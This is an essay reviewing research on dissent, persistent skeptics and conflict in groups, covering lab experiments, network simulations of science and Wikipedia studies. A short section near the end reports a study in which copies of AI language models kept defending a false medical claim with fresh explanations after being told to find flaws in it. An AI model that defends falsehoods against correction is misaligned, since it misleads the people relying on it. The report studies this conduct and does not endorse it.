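Many of these experiments use a hidden profile, a task in which group members can find the best answer only by pooling what each alone knows. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives a small example in which three people must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing, so A is the better choice. But nobody starts with all eleven facts.

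| | Facts known in favour of A | Facts known in favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| First member | 1, 2, 3 | All four |
| Second member | 1, 4, 5 | All four |
| Third member | 1, 6, 7 | All four |
| The group together | All seven | All four |

Each member starts out preferring B because they know four facts that favor it and only three that favor A. If they share everything they know, they will see that seven facts favor A and four favor B. If they only compare preferences, they will choose B unanimously, and their agreement will look like evidence that B is right.

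Discussion often fails to correct the mistake, because a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each member has an even chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows, a fact known to all three will come up with probability 7/8, and a fact known to only one with probability 1/2. On average the group will hear 3.5 facts for B (4 × 7/8) and about 3.9 for A (7/8 + 6 × 1/2), so most of A's lead disappears. People also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, in this case B, and that tendency could easily remove the rest of the lead.

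Stasser and Titus had students meet in groups of four to choose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member had read all the information about the candidates, 83 percent of the groups chose A. When each member had read only part of it, 18 percent did. In one version of the task, 61 percent of the students preferred candidate B before they met, and 75 percent preferred B afterwards.

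Stasser and Titus hoped that disagreement would bring out more facts, so in some groups they gave two members descriptions that favoured B and two members descriptions that favoured C. Only 12 percent of these groups chose A, compared with 24 percent of the groups in which all the descriptions favoured B. With about twenty groups of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the planned conflict showed no benefit. All seven groups that chose A included at least two people who already preferred him.

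The plan may have failed because it produced too little conflict. Students did not always prefer the candidate that their descriptions favoured. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001), in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, calculated that at most 15 of the 57 groups in the experiment had the intended mix of preferences. In their own experiment, groups of three chose among three candidates for a professorship. Half of the groups whose members all preferred different candidates chose the best one, compared with 5 percent of groups with a lone dissenter and none of the groups that began in agreement. But when three people each prefer a different one of three candidates, one of them must prefer the best, so the result could not show whether the groups benefited from disagreement or from having a member who was already right.

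### Choosing a pilot

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked groups of students to act as an airline's selection committee and choose a long-distance pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. In most groups, each student saw only six of the ten points about each candidate: three good and three bad for C, and four good and two bad for each rival. In trials with other students, 87 percent of those who saw all the points chose C, compared with 11 percent of those who saw only some.

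The researchers let the students study their sheets, asked them privately whom they preferred, and used their answers to form groups of three with particular combinations of preferences, rather than trying to create preferences by varying what people read. Because three inferior candidates looked about equally good, three people could disagree completely and all be wrong. The researchers then collected the sheets and told the students that one candidate was clearly the best and that each group member knew things the others did not. The students talked until they agreed. The results cover 135 groups.

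| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 100% |
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two preferred one wrong candidate, the third preferred another | 28% |
| All three preferred different wrong candidates | 25% |
| Two preferred the same wrong candidate, the third preferred the best | 65% |
| Two preferred different wrong candidates, the third preferred the best | 59% |

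When all three members initially favored the same wrong candidate, only 2 of 28 groups chose the right one. When members favored different wrong candidates, 12 of 46 groups chose the right one, though none of their members had initially wanted that candidate. When one member initially favored the right candidate, 26 of 42 groups chose correctly. Among groups that disagreed, it made no difference to these rates whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with one another.

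A correct dissenter therefore helped a great deal. The evidence that a mistaken one helps is weaker. The gap between 2 of 28 and 12 of 46 is only just statistically significant, and would not be if one more of the groups that began in agreement had found the right pilot. In *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, Klocke (2007) gave 30 groups a similar task after training some of them to avoid the usual mistakes. Dissent had no significant effect overall, and there was only weak evidence that it improved decisions among the untrained groups. With so few groups, he could have missed a moderate benefit.

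Schulz-Hardt and colleagues filmed the discussions to see how dissent had helped. Groups that began with a disagreement mentioned 71 percent of the available facts, against 54 percent in groups that began in agreement. The groups that disagreed also repeated facts about twice as often and talked for 26 minutes instead of 15. In one group that began in agreement, nobody mentioned any facts. The members told each other whom they preferred and chose that candidate.

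Dissent improved decisions because it led groups to talk more about candidate C. If one member preferred C, that person kept the group discussing him. If nobody did, the group discussed C more mainly because it argued longer. Students defending A against B and D brought up more facts of every kind, including facts about C. They also became less inclined to repeat what everyone already knew, but this seems to have mattered less.

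A mistaken critic can help a group by prompting others to share information they would otherwise have withheld. A research community may have less of this unshared information than a hiring committee, because researchers publish much of what they know. But they often keep failed experiments and doubts to themselves, and an argument might bring some of these out.

### Playing the critic

If the benefit of dissent comes from the argument rather than the person making it, a community might exclude a tiresome critic and ask a more agreeable member to make the same case. The Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate from 1587 to 1983 to argue against candidates for sainthood. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, has compared devil's advocates with authentic dissenters, who hold the views they argue for. She describes two of her experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality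 & Health, 2018).

In the first study, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much money to award an accident victim. They all favoured a low sum. Each saw messages that seemed to come from the other three, but Nemeth's team had written them in advance. In some groups, one of the three argued for a high award. Some participants believed this was the person's real opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate, but both saw identical arguments.

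Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter considered both sides, and more of their thoughts were their own rather than paraphrases of what they had read. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the opinion they already held, which suggests that the exercise had reassured them.

The second experiment, published by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each participant proposed as many solutions as possible. There were three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned case, and one known to believe it. The third differed from an authentic dissenter only in having been asked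 to argue. Even so, only the authentic dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions.

Nemeth suggests that people argue differently with someone who is playing a part because they can't hope to change that person's mind. She also thinks that a real dissenter shows courage, which makes others wonder whether they are mistaken. Her experiments did not test these explanations separately. They measured thoughts and proposed solutions, not whether a group reached the right answer.

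Experiments on group decisions give similar but less one-sided results. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports on 201 employees and managers who worked in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already favour, and including someone who really preferred another option reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey studied groups that repeatedly divided money between two options. The tendency to persist with a losing choice weakened in groups that had both a real difference of opinion and a devil's advocate. An assigned role might therefore usefully add to real disagreement, perhaps because it gives everyone permission to criticise.

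Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two older reviews, by Schwenk in 1990 and Katzenstein in 1996, as showing that devil's advocates and similar techniques improve group decisions. But they point out that these techniques also organise the discussion, which may be what helps the group, rather than the disagreement. The reviews do not really contradict Nemeth's main finding, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic and still be worse than someone who actually disagrees.

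Nemeth herself has praised one substitute for authentic dissent. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes an investment company that, after choosing a stock, requires someone to spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about it. She calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent", though she offers it as an example, not an experimental result. A research community could do the same with its core claim, and the memo would probably be better than ten minutes of role-playing. But the person who writes it has usually read the same papers and talked to the same people as everyone else in the community, so a skeptic from another field may know something that no member could put in the memo.

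### Arguing about the work and about each other

Real dissenters may improve a decision and still make a team unpleasant to work in. Team researchers therefore distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal friction. *Task versus relationship conflict, team performance, and team member satisfaction* (2003), a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others), found that both kinds were associated with worse performance and lower satisfaction. Many textbooks had long taught that task conflict was good for teams.

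De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, repeated the analysis with 116 studies of 8,880 groups. Relationship conflict still looked harmful, but they found no strong negative link between task conflict and performance. Task conflict looked better where it was less closely tied to relationship conflict, in top management teams, and in studies that measured decision quality or financial results instead of overall performance.

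The newest meta-analysis, *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, by Zhenyu Yuan, Jingfeng Yin and Jiaqing Sun, has less encouraging results. It covers task conflict, relationship conflict, and conflict over procedure and status. All four were associated with worse performance, according to *The Myth of Productive Conflict*, a summary from UIC Business at Yuan's university. The study's *Online Appendix* gives a correlation with performance of −0.09 for task conflict and −0.28 for relationship conflict. Squaring these correlations shows that task conflict could account for less than 1 percent of the variation in performance between teams, and relationship conflict for about 8 percent.

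These are correlations, so some of the teams may have quarrelled because they were doing badly. Many of the studies also measured how well a team worked in general, and an argument that improves one decision may delay the team's other work. De Wit and colleagues found task conflict least harmful to decision quality, which is the closer comparison for a community that wants to know whether its core claim is true.

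The two kinds of conflict are harder for the people involved to separate, because a dissenter who starts by disputing the work often ends up disliked. In *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups*, Curşeu, Schruijer and Fodor (2017) followed 92 student groups at a Dutch university for a semester. At the end, each group mapped how twenty ideas from the course were related, and the researchers scored the map's complexity. They also asked students whether one or two members had often expressed very different ideas, and whether people felt that the others accepted their contributions. Groups with more dissent drew more complex maps when acceptance was average or high, but there was no detectable link when acceptance was low. A complex map isn't necessarily accurate, and the measures of dissent and acceptance relied on students' reports about their own groups. Still,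 the result fits a meta-analysis of 45 studies by DeChurch and colleagues (2013), which concluded that how teams handle their differences matters at least as much as what the differences are.

Curşeu and colleagues also draw on an older theory that members earn credit with a group by cooperating and spend it by dissenting. There is some evidence that dissenters do have more influence if they have agreed with the group first. A persistent skeptic who has objected to everything for six years has presumably run out of credit, so a good new objection from that person may persuade fewer people than the same objection from a newcomer.

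They mention another earlier finding, that groups developed more complex shared understanding after the dissenter left, apparently because the members no longer felt threatened and could think about what the person had said. This counts against keeping a dissenter at all costs, but it gives no reason to keep dissenters out from the start, because these groups had already heard the dissent. It suggests that a community might still learn from a critic after it stops arguing with them.

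### Wikipedia's mixed teams

Wikipedia offers evidence on disagreement among people who have strong opinions and can leave whenever they like. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied about 233,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from how much text they had added to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism, and used a computer program to rate article quality. Articles by politically mixed teams rated higher than articles by teams that leaned one way or consisted of moderates. The link was by far the strongest for political articles, but it also appeared in science.

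Shi and colleagues report that a one-unit increase in a team's political spread multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 19 for political articles and by about 2 for the other subjects. One unit is the difference between a team whose members all have the same politics and a team split evenly between the two extremes. The spread among all editors of political articles was 0.04, so differences between real teams were much smaller than the figure of 19 suggests.

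On the pages where editors discuss each article, the mixed teams argued more, and about a narrower set of topics. They appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as the requirement of a neutral point of view, and their arguments were less heated. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, also describes editors' mixed politics as one of the Serbian edition's strengths.

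Balance seems to have been important. Some of the editors Shi and colleagues surveyed said that when one person tried to correct an article maintained by a like-minded group, the conflict was more bitter and often ended with a ban. The survey had only 118 responses, so this is an impression and not a measured rate. A persistent skeptic in a research community is usually in the position of that lone editor.

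Shi and colleagues acknowledge that editors who choose to work with opponents may be unusual, so putting opponents together at random might not have the same effect. The program also rated the text of an article, not the truth of its claims. And Wikipedia publishes one article on each subject, so opponents who want to influence it have to agree on a text. Most research communities lack this advantage, because scientists who disagree can publish separate papers without ever talking to each other.

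### Committees that meet once

The laboratory groups differ from research communities in ways that affect how far their results apply. Most of the students in the pilot experiment had probably never worked together, and they needed to get along for less than an hour. The experiment probably understates the harm dissent can do, because nobody had to decide whether to come back the next day and face the same critic. On online forums, for example, rude critics may drive others away. Strangers may also use information differently from people who know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the guilty person in a criminal case. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best, but when members had different clues, groups that included people who knew each other did best. Members of an established community may therefore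 be better than the student committees at sharing what they know, and have less need of a dissenter to draw it out.

The experiments also had a known best answer, and in the pilot task the researchers told the students that one existed. That gave the students a reason to keep looking, whereas members of a research community may believe they have finished. Stasser and Titus defined "best" as the option that most of the group's information supports, and noted that it need not be the correct one. If all the evidence a community has collected is misleading in the same direction, its members could share every fact and still be wrong. They would need a critic who brings new evidence or shows them that they have misread what they have.

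Nobody in these experiments repeated an objection for years. Nemeth's scripted dissenter held out for eight rounds, and she thinks persistence is part of what makes dissent work. To study longer periods, researchers have mostly had to simulate communities. But the pilot task suggests why the benefit of dissent might fade. Each student in a hidden-profile group knew eight facts that the others did not. Once an argument had brought out all of these facts, repeating it could not reveal any more. Research communities, however, keep collecting evidence, so an old objection can become useful again when somebody learns something relevant to it.

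## What do models of science show about members who never change their minds?

Philosophers and economists have studied longer disagreements with computer simulations in which imaginary researchers run trials, read one another's results and revise their opinions. Many of these simulations are based on a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998. The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied it to scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

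Suppose that a group of doctors treats a disease with an old drug that cures half of all patients. A new drug is either slightly better or slightly worse, and nobody knows which. Each doctor starts with some confidence, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better. The simulation then repeats the same round many times:

1. Doctors whose confidence is above 0.5 give the new drug to a batch of patients. The others prescribe the old one.
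2. Doctors who tried the new drug tell their contacts how many patients recovered.
3. Everyone who has seen results revises their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence.

Doctors already know how well the old drug works, so they learn nothing by prescribing it. If they all return to it, they will get no more evidence about the new drug and will never find out if they have made a mistake.

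### One update with numbers

Suppose the new drug cures either 60 percent of patients or 40 percent, and a doctor's confidence that it cures 60 percent is 0.6. She tries it on ten patients, and seven recover. That result is about five times as likely if the cure rate is 60 percent as if it is 40 percent, because (0.6/0.4)⁷ × (0.4/0.6)³ = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1. Bayes' rule multiplies her original odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, by 5.1. Her new odds are 7.6 to 1, a confidence of 0.88.

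*Temporal Network Epistemology* (Michalski, Serwata and colleagues, 2022) gives the general formula. With these cure rates, the formula multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each recovery and divides them by 1.5 for each failure. If only four of the ten patients recover, the doctor's odds fall to 0.67 and her confidence to 0.4, so she goes back to the old drug. A drug that cures 60 percent of patients will do this badly or worse in about one in six batches of ten.

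### How a group drops the better method

Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers. The new treatment is better, but the two researchers who try it both get mildly disappointing results. Each result is 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse than if it is better. All four researchers then hear about both results.

| Researcher | Confidence at first | Treatment tried | Confidence after both results |
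|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 |

Nobody's confidence is now above 0.5, so all four use the old treatment from then on, even though the new one is better. The chance of two such results is 16 percent. If D had not heard about C's result, her confidence would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial, which might have corrected the mistake.

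Zollman then simulated larger groups, 10,000 times for each arrangement. In one arrangement the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, and in another everyone saw everything. The rings settled on the better treatment more often, but the fully connected groups reached it much faster. For groups of up to six, he tried every possible arrangement. Four of the five most reliable had only just enough links to connect everyone. When a few researchers in a group with sparse links get unlucky results, some of the others never hear about those results and carry on testing. Good results also spread slowly, which is why sparse groups take longer.

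### Stubborn researchers

In a 2010 paper, Zollman found that stubbornness can have the same effect as poor communication. He gave some simulated researchers extreme initial opinions that took a lot of evidence to change.

The two-drug example shows why this helps. A stubborn doctor can persist through bad luck and still give up on a drug that works poorly. If her confidence is 0.99, her odds are 99 to 1. When four of her ten patients recover, the odds fall to 44 to 1 and she continues. She would stop only after six such batches. Six in a row are very unlikely if the drug cures 60 percent of patients. If it cures only 40 percent, four recoveries in ten is the average result, so she will probably give up after about six batches.

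Zollman calls the benefit transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for researchers to test the rival options and then ends. His historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which most doctors dropped after an influential study in 1954 and accepted only decades later. He thinks a few dogmatic defenders might have kept it under study. But when he combined extreme opinions with sparse communication in his model, disagreement lasted so long that the groups failed to agree on the better option.

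Someone whose confidence in a claim is exactly 1 or 0 will never change their mind, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can alter those values. When doctors are choosing between an old drug and a new one, the effect on the others depends on which drug this person prefers. A doctor who always prescribes the new drug keeps producing results, so her colleagues can return to it if they abandoned it by accident. If the new drug is worse, they will learn that from her results too, and mainly her own patients will suffer. A doctor who always prescribes the old drug produces no new evidence, but her colleagues can find the truth without her. If a doctor who never changes her mind has picked the worse drug, the group will never be unanimous, although everyone else may still be right.

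A persistent skeptic could resemble either doctor. One who keeps investigating an explanation that everyone else has dropped is useful even if nobody can persuade her, while one who only declines to accept the core claim contributes much less. On this account, a community doesn't need to convert either, so it has little reason to keep arguing with them, but it has a strong reason to keep reading the investigator's results.

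### Easy questions need no holdouts

In Zollman's original simulations, the new method worked 50.1 percent of the time and the old one 50 percent, a difference that takes about a million trials to see clearly. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the model with a wide range of settings and found that the advantage of sparse groups soon vanished as the question became easier. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, a sparse ring network was less than two percentage points more reliable when the new method worked 51 percent of the time, and no more reliable when it worked 52.5 percent of the time.

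Larger groups also had less to gain, because they collected more evidence. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original tiny difference, the ring found the truth in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12 percent of runs. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group. If each round were a five-year medical trial, the ring would take nearly 10,000 years and the connected group 100.

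Sparse communication helps mainly when few people work on a question, they have little data, and the rival answers are hard to tell apart. Some communities with noisy feedback fit that description. Even for them, Rosenstock and colleagues think it odd to respond to a shortage of evidence by sharing less of it. They would rather have some researchers stay stubborn or keep exploring unpromising options, or have a rule that nobody settles a question until a certain amount of data is in. They also warn that nobody knows how closely real communities match any of these models.

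### When people discount results from the other side

*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) contains the closest simulated equivalent of disengagement. In its model, researchers receive everyone's results but put less trust in those from people who disagree with them. This is a reasonable habit for an individual. Most people would be wary of political documents sent by an uncle with strange ideas about auras.

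In one version of the rule, researchers completely ignore anyone whose confidence differs from theirs by 0.5 or more. Suppose the doctor whose confidence rose from 0.6 to 0.88 reports her seven recoveries to a colleague whose confidence is 0.3. If the colleague trusted the report fully, his confidence would rise to 0.68 and he would start testing the new drug. Because he discounts it, he reaches only 0.45 and stays with the old drug. The gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so he will discount her next report more heavily.

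A colleague who starts at 0.2 does worse. Discounting the doctor's evidence leaves him at 0.27, whereas full trust would have taken him to 0.56, enough to try the drug. He is now 0.61 away from her and will ignore everything she reports, however many patients recover, unless her confidence drops or someone with a view between theirs starts testing.

Without discounting, every simulated community eventually agreed, usually on the better method. With discounting, 40 percent of runs across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried ended in agreement on the better method, 10 percent in agreement on the worse one, and 50 percent in a permanent split. The percentages depend on the settings, but stronger distrust reliably left more researchers with the wrong answer. When distrust never grew strong enough for anyone to ignore a colleague completely, communities still agreed eventually, but took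 two or three times as long.

In these runs, the skeptics of the better method lose out. But the same rule could mislead a majority. If nine doctors have a confidence of 0.1 in the better method and one has a confidence of 0.9, the nine will ignore her results even if she runs honest trials for the rest of her career. A community can avoid this harm if it keeps reading a critic's work after it stops replying to her, although in practice people who stop replying to someone often stop reading them too.

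Distrust can also spread from one subject to another. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, simulated researchers who worked on several unrelated questions and trusted one another according to how far they agreed across all the questions. The group tended to split into factions whose members agreed on every question. Colleagues who distrust a skeptic about the core claim may therefore not listen to her on a subject she understands better than they do.

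Cutting contact altogether can have a similar effect. Michalski and colleagues ran Zollman's model on 110 days of records of real people's contacts, in which links appeared and faded. Parts of the network that had lost touch with each other sometimes settled on different answers. A ban could cause the same split if the critic's supporters also leave.

Doctors on each side of the Lyme disease debate distrust the other side's studies, so O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that independent researchers review the evidence. Each side may be more willing to believe someone whose opinion is not too far from its own. In the model, such a person could again influence the skeptical colleague.

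### The pull of the majority

The researchers in these simulations always act on what they believe. In Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, they also prefer to do what their neighbours do. They add a small bonus to a method's expected success rate for each neighbour who uses it, and subtract the same amount for each neighbour who uses the other method.

Suppose a doctor thinks a new drug cures 54 percent of patients and the old one 50 percent, but she also prefers to prescribe what her five colleagues do. Each colleague adds half a percentage point to her score for the drug they use and subtracts half a point from the other. When all five use the old drug, it scores 52.5 and the new one 51.5, so she prescribes the old one against her own judgment. If one colleague switches, the old drug scores 51.5 and the new one 52.5, and she switches too. The colleague gave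 her no evidence, but made it less uncomfortable to act on what she already believed. Her patients will now provide data that the group would not otherwise have had.

Charles Maitland, a British doctor of the early eighteenth century, may be a historical example of conformity. In Turkey he had overseen variolation, in which a doctor puts pus from a smallpox sore into a scratch to cause a mild case and later immunity. He knew it worked, but back in England he hesitated to perform it in front of other doctors. Weatherall and O'Connor say they cannot be sure conformity was the reason. In their simulations, the wish to conform generally made communities less accurate, and in some networks it split them permanently.

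This gives a community another reason to let a skeptic stay visible after members have stopped answering. If some members quietly share the skeptic's doubts, banning the one person who voices them will make those members less likely to act on their doubts. The benefit of letting the skeptic stay is greatest when others would not mind resembling the skeptic. If the only open doubter calls people frauds, members with quiet doubts may be even more reluctant to speak up.

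### Members who mislead

Stubborn researchers help in Zollman's model partly because they report their results honestly. In 2015 the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added an "intransigently biased agent", such as a company scientist, who tests only the worse method and always gets inflated results. This agent pulled the community towards the wrong answer. The other researchers did much better when they could give less weight to a source whose results looked very unlikely given their own beliefs.

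Discounting therefore protects a community that contains a biased member but divides one whose members are all honest. Part of the difference is that Holman and Bruner's researchers judge a colleague's results, while O'Connor and Weatherall's judge the colleague's opinions. Judging results is safer but still risky, because some researchers whom the biased agent has already influenced find the inflated numbers plausible. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting a source whose results keep differing statistically from those of most other sources. This test is harder to apply to a skeptic who is the only person investigating a question, because there are no other results to compare.

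A biased source can mislead people without falsifying anything. If one honest trial in six makes a good drug look bad, someone who passes on only those trials can make it look useless. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which cigarette companies set up in 1954, selectively shared misleading results in this way. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) model how propagandists affect policy makers, who listen to scientists but don't influence them. Michalski and colleagues sum up the finding by saying that even a small percentage of propagandists can ruin a community's learning.

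These models suggest checking whether a persistent skeptic reports evidence on both sides, because one who does adds to what the community knows even if she never changes her mind. If she mentions only studies that support her view, she makes the evidence misleading, and readers who don't know how she chose the studies cannot correct for it. Defenders of a core claim can select evidence in the same way, and a community will probably be slower to notice.

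### Temporary dissent among AI models

*When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) tested temporary and permanent dissent in groups of AI language models. Five copies of the same model discussed a false claim as though it were settled, for example that eating only lemons cures cancer. After four rounds, a message corrected the claim, and Arman recorded whether the group accepted the correction. In some groups, a monitoring program detected when the five answers had become too similar and prompted every copy to find a flaw in the consensus.

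With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 43.9 percent of ordinary groups accepted the correction, compared with 61.6 percent of groups given the instruction to dissent and 57.4 percent of groups given it at random moments. Only 35.8 percent of groups whose members had permanent roles, including a "skeptical contrarian", accepted it. This pattern resembles Zollman's, in which disagreement helps if it is temporary.

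The result did not hold for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Groups given the instruction accepted the correction 26.1 percent of the time, compared with 27.1 percent for ordinary groups. The instruction did make the answers more varied, but the copies differed mainly over why the false claim was true. In a sample of replies, 94 percent defended the claim with a new explanation, compared with 24 percent for GPT-4o mini.

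Both models are far behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The dissenters were also told to dissent, as Nemeth's devil's advocates were, so the poor result for permanent roles does not show what a sincere skeptic would have done. But human groups can make Gemini's mistake too. A community whose members constantly argue about the details of a core claim may take this as proof that it welcomes dissent, even if nobody ever questions the claim itself.

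### Critics who bring arguments

The critics in most of these simulations contribute new data, while most real critics contribute arguments. Dingle ran no experiments on relativity, and the retired statistician who disputes the earthquake warning is reading the same records as the seismologists. This difference matters for the case for persistence because a doctor who tests a drug for a tenth year has more patients to report on, but a critic who repeats an objection for a tenth year usually has nothing new.

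The simulated researchers in Zollman's model also agree on what every result means. They know that the new drug cures either 60 percent of patients or 40, and they count recoveries in the same way. Many disputes with persistent skeptics are about what counts as evidence or how to interpret it, such as which old earthquakes belong in the record or whether conclusions about a coffee-fetching robot apply to real machines. Reading other people's results also takes no effort in the model, and nobody spends time on replies or leaves because of an insult.

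Borg, Frey and colleagues (2018) tried to model debate more realistically in *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry*. Their simulated scientists explore rival theories made up of linked arguments. When a scientist finds that an argument from another theory undermines her own, she looks for a counterargument. From time to time, she counts the arguments in each theory that can be defended against all known attacks, and she switches theories if hers has fallen too far behind. Listening to colleagues takes time she could have spent on research.

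In this model, sharing more information never did noticeable harm and often helped groups finish sooner, which goes against Zollman's result. Scientists who hid objections to their own theory were less likely to end up favouring the best theory when they collaborated only with people who shared their own. This supports listening to critics who know the weak points of a view that everyone in a group holds. But the model has no one like Dingle in it, because each objection is new when a scientist discovers it, and once she has found a counterargument, nobody tells her that the counterargument misses the point.

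Besides making arguments, critics show which side they are on. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated a simplified version of the eighteenth-century dispute over burning. Chemists had thought that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, but some materials gain weight when they burn, because they take up oxygen. In one experiment, 24 simulated researchers began by favouring phlogiston, and then the evidence changed. Four saw the new evidence clearly and twenty saw only faint signs of it. The twenty came to favour oxygen within the simulated period only if their colleagues told them which theory those colleagues favoured. Hearing what colleagues predicted under each theory was not enough.

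So even a skeptic's simple statement that she does not believe the core claim may tell people something that a discussion of details would leave out. Such statements helped here because the four well-informed researchers were right. If they had been confidently wrong, the same messages would presumably have spread their error. Hallgren and colleagues point out that their experiments do not test whether a community gains from keeping an unpopular theory, because every researcher always has both theories available and nobody chooses which experiments to run.

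## What do abrasive critics cost, and does moderation help?

The simulations leave out the harm an abrasive critic does to a real community. Members spend hours on replies, some people leave, and others avoid a subject because they expect a fight over it. Researchers have measured departures much better than lost hours or avoided subjects. Much of the best evidence comes from Wikipedia, which keeps a public record of its volunteers' edits and comments.

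### Insults and departures

Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, analysed 57 million comments that editors of six language editions left on one another's user talk pages. Messages on these pages are addressed to a particular editor, so an insult there has an obvious target. They used a program to score the comments and counted one as toxic if roughly eight in ten people would call it toxic.

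They then counted each recipient's active days, meaning days with at least one edit, in the 100 days before the comment and the 100 days after it. Some editors would have become less active anyway, so the researchers made the same count for similarly active editors who had received an ordinary comment. On English Wikipedia, active days fell by an average of 1.2 more among insulted editors than among the comparison editors. The averages for the other editions ranged from 0.3 days (Italian) to 1.9 (French). Smirnov and colleagues warn against comparing languages, because the program may be stricter in some than in others.

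They estimate the total loss on English Wikipedia at 265 human-years. A human-year here means 365 days on which somebody made at least one edit, and an edit may take a minute, so the loss is smaller than it sounds. Editors' responses also varied widely around the average, with some carrying on as before and others never coming back.

Newcomers were the most likely to leave. On English Wikipedia, 47 percent of new editors stop after one contribution, compared with 0.7 percent of those who have just made their hundredth. Editors who received a toxic comment after their first or second contribution were 1.8 times less likely to continue. If that ratio held for first contributions on the English site, about 29 of every 100 newcomers who received a toxic comment would return, instead of 53.

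These figures are correlations. The 2023 preprint was titled *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, but the published title replaced the causal verb with "are associated with". The change was justified because, as Smirnov and colleagues point out, a wider quarrel could both provoke an insult and make its target less active. A newcomer who receives a hostile message may also have had an edit deleted, and may leave because of the deletion.

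Editors' own accounts suggest that hostility causes some departures. Smirnov and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedians in which 20 percent of those who had witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing for a while, and 5 percent said they had stopped altogether. The survey was voluntary and probably missed many editors who had already left for good.

The analysis did not separate skeptics from people who defend accepted views, so it measures the harm done by insults in general. An experienced editor who mocks a beginner does the same kind of damage as a crank who abuses an expert. A skeptic who politely asks the same question for six years would not appear in these data.

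### Rejected newcomers

Gatekeeping can also drive away newcomers. By the early 2010s, Wikipedia's number of active editors had been falling for years. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker et al., 2013) connects the decline to newcomers who did not stay. As the site grew, experienced editors made quality control stricter and used automated tools to undo unwanted changes. They rejected more of the newcomers' work, and more newcomers left. Smirnov and colleagues describe their own result as complementing this one, since insults and rejection both affect newcomers most.

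Halfaker and colleagues also found that newer editors had little success in changing Wikipedia's formal rules. This evidence is observational too, and the site had good reasons to become stricter, because anyone can vandalise an article. But the finding suggests that a community should avoid raising its general barriers to deal with one person. If a forum gets so tired of one critic that it requires everyone to read fifty old threads before questioning the core claim, the critic, who has already read them, will carry on, but a student with a new objection may give up.

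### Unprofessional reviews

Scientists meet abrasive critics in peer review, where the critics are usually anonymous. Silbiger and Stubler (2019), in *Unprofessional peer reviews disproportionately harm underrepresented groups in STEM*, surveyed 1,106 people in science and engineering from 46 countries. They defined unprofessional comments as those that are unethical or irrelevant to the work, such as cruel remarks, attacks on the author, or personal opinion in place of evidence. They told respondents not to count reviews that were only frank or harsh.

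Of the respondents, 58 percent had received an unprofessional review, and most of those had received more than one. White men, men of colour, white women and women of colour were about equally likely to report one. (The researchers grouped the few non-binary respondents with the women.) But the groups differed in how much they said the reviews had made them doubt their ability. The estimated chance of answering "not at all" was 40 percent for white men, 30 percent for men of colour, 23 percent for women of colour and 20 percent for white women. Women of colour were the most likely to report a serious delay to their careers.

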